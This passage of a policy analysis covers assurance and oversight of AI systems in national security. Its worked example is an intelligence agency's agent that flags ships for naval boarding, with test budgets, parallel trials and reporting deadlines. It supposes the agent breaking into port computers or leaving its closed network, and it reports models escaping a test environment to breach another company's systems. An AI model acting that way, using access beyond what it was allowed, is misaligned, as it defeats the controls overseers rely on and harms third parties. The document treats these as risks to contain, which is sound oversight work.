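A committee that gets a secret notice about software can at least ask its auditors to look into it and put a condition in the next defence bill, although legislators act slowly and few have the expertise. Presidents have generally sent Congress the reports that the War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires within 48 hours of entering hostilities, but they have disputed its 60-day limit on fighting without authorisation. So fixed deadlines for information can work even when the limits attached to them don't.

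### Spending on assurance as well as speed

A buyer who ignores cost can afford checks that other buyers would not pay for. The Pentagon's four AI contracts could cost up to about $400 million a year. Spending a tenth of that on checks would come to $40 million, four times CAISI's budget.

The computing power for tests is often cheap. At the median price per run of AISI's test on the Zero Energy network, a thousand runs would cost $168,000. Skilled people are scarcer, so an agency should spend on hiring and training them first. The White House has ordered officials to start setting up a reserve of outside AI experts who could help when agencies need them.

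A buyer can also pay for a second system. Suppose two models from different developers are each wrong in 5% of cases, and an analyst reviews every case where they disagree. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 0.25% of cases. If half of each model's errors come from a shared cause, such as an old database, both are wrong in about 2.6%. A second model would probably not have saved the school in Minab unless it had used a newer source.

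This is the only one of the six measures that can save time, because several teams can test at once. But an agency could pay for friendly testers who approve everything quickly. Paying teams for the serious faults they find and letting an inspector general choose the teams would both help. No budget will make up for leaders who, unlike those of the naval reactor programme, don't insist on safety.

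### A complete assessment

Suppose an intelligence agency wants an AI agent that reads intercepted messages and shipping records to identify ships carrying weapons parts, which the navy would then board. An analyst takes an hour on each case, which costs $100. In the developer's trials, the agent does about as well, but at launch it costs $10,000 a case. The agency wants to run 50 cases a day. Banks and insurers, which screen ships for sanctions, will buy the same agent when it costs no more than an analyst.

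#### Head start and approval

If prices fall tenfold a year, the launch premium of 100 gives the agency a two-year head start. Price is the obstacle here, because the agent can already do the job. If approval takes 203 days, as it did for ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the agency is still 527 days ahead of the banks.

#### Faults likely to appear

In 527 days the agency would run about 26,000 cases. It would have a 93% chance of encountering a fault that occurs once in 10,000 cases and a 23% chance of encountering one that occurs once in 100,000. The most likely serious faults are ordinary mistakes, such as the agent relying on an outdated record of who owns a ship or confusing two ships with similar names. A less likely but more alarming fault would be the agent breaking into a port's computers to get better evidence.

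#### Oversight that applies

Directive 3000.09 does not cover the agent because it only gives advice. If 40 analysts use it, it also has too few users to fall under the Pentagon's new assessments of major AI systems. The inspector general can investigate the agent, and the agency must tell the intelligence committees about significant failures, but with no fixed deadline. California may require the developer to publish a report on the model and to disclose an escape that injures someone, unless the federal contract conflicts with those duties. Before the first boarding, the agent therefore faces security approval and any other checks the agency chooses to make.

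#### Choosing the safeguards

Government testers should run 1,000 cases during the approval period, with the agency's full computing budget. If the agent never tries to get into another system, they can be 95% confident that it would try less than once in about 330 cases. At 50 cases a day, that could still mean about one attempt a week. Testing alone can't rule out this risk, so the agency should give the agent copies of the data on a network with no outside connection. Software barriers may not be enough. eWeek reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broke into another company's systems.

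After approval, the agent should work alongside analysts for 60 days, with nobody acting on its answers. About seven analysts could do the parallel work, which would cover 3,000 cases. If the agent never wrongly accuses a ship in those cases, the agency can be 95% confident that its rate of wrongful accusations is below one in 1,000 cases. The first boardings would begin on day 263, still 467 days before the banks start.

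Once boardings begin, an officer should check every accusation against something the agent has not seen, such as a recent photograph of the ship. If the agent makes a mistake in one of every 1,000 cases and this check catches nine in ten of those mistakes, the navy would board two or three innocent ships before the banks start. The government might accept that for boardings, with compensation for the owners, but it could not accept it for sinking ships. Showing that the agent wrongly accuses a ship less than once in 100,000 cases would take 300,000 cases without a false accusation, or more than 16 years at this pace, so no practical trial could justify sinking a ship on the agent's accusation alone.

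The reporting channel restores some of the safety margin for everyone else. If banks and insurers run 100,000 cases a day, they will run into the one-in-10,000 fault about ten times on their first day. The agency will probably have run into it more than a year earlier, and the developer can fix it before the banks and insurers start if someone has passed on an invented example of the fault. The contract should give the agency 14 days to approve or reject each safety fix. The intelligence committees should hear about the first boarding, and any mistaken one, within seven days.

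The tests would cost up to $10 million in computing, and the 60-day trial about $7 million, because the price would have fallen by then. The analysts' time adds $300,000. Running the agent from day 263 until the banks start would cost about $14 million. The agency would therefore spend more on checking the agent than on using it, which a company watching its costs would be unlikely to do.

#### Findings that justify delay

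If the agent makes one wrong accusation in the trial, the agency should extend the trial from 60 days to about 95, and if it makes two, to about 126. Extending a trial after a failure slightly weakens the 95% confidence, so after a third the agency should send the agent back to its developer. The agency should also delay deployment if officers approve a wrong accusation with the independent evidence in front of them, since the plan relies on their review. If the agent tries to leave the closed network, the agency should stop the deployment until the testers can explain the attempt and have repeated their 1,000 cases without another.

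#### A small price advantage, or a rival that deploys first

The table shows how the dates change if the agent costs only three times an analyst's wage at launch, or if a rival state is already using a similar agent. In the second case, the agency has enough testers and an approved supplier, so it finishes approval in 30 days.

| | Original case | Small price advantage | Rival deploys first |
|---|---|---|---|
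| Approval complete | Day 203 | Day 203 | Day 30 |
| Trial alongside analysts | 60 days | 60 days | 6 days, then 54 more during limited use |
| First boardings | Day 263 | Day 263 | Day 90 |
| Banks and insurers start | Day 730 | Day 174 | Day 730 |
| Agency's lead at first boarding | 467 days | 89 days behind | 640 days |

If the price advantage is small, the banks start 29 days before approval is complete. By the time approval is complete, they have run 2.9 million cases and almost certainly encountered the one-in-100,000 fault, whether or not they recognised it. The agency can learn from their reports and cut back its general tests. It still needs the 60-day trial because the banks don't have its intercepted messages, so they will not find the faults in its own records.

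Once a rival deploys, the agency has more to lose from each day of delay, but its own agent is no more accurate. If the agent wrongly accuses a ship once in 100 cases, skipping the trial would produce 30 wrong accusations in the first 60 days and about three mistaken boardings. Six days of parallel work, or 300 cases, would have a 95% chance of revealing a fault that common. The agency could then let the agent choose which ships to photograph, where a mistake wastes a satellite pass, and finish the trial before the navy boards anyone.

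Officials should also ask how good the evidence about the rival is. AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A rival that depends on such models may well have deployed first with a worse agent, and its mistakes would be a poor reason to hurry. A secret model could be much better, and the White House has told the intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI. If that information shows the rival is using its agent to hide weapons shipments from the navy, the agency has a case for starting the photographs on day 36, but the limit for boardings should stay where it was.
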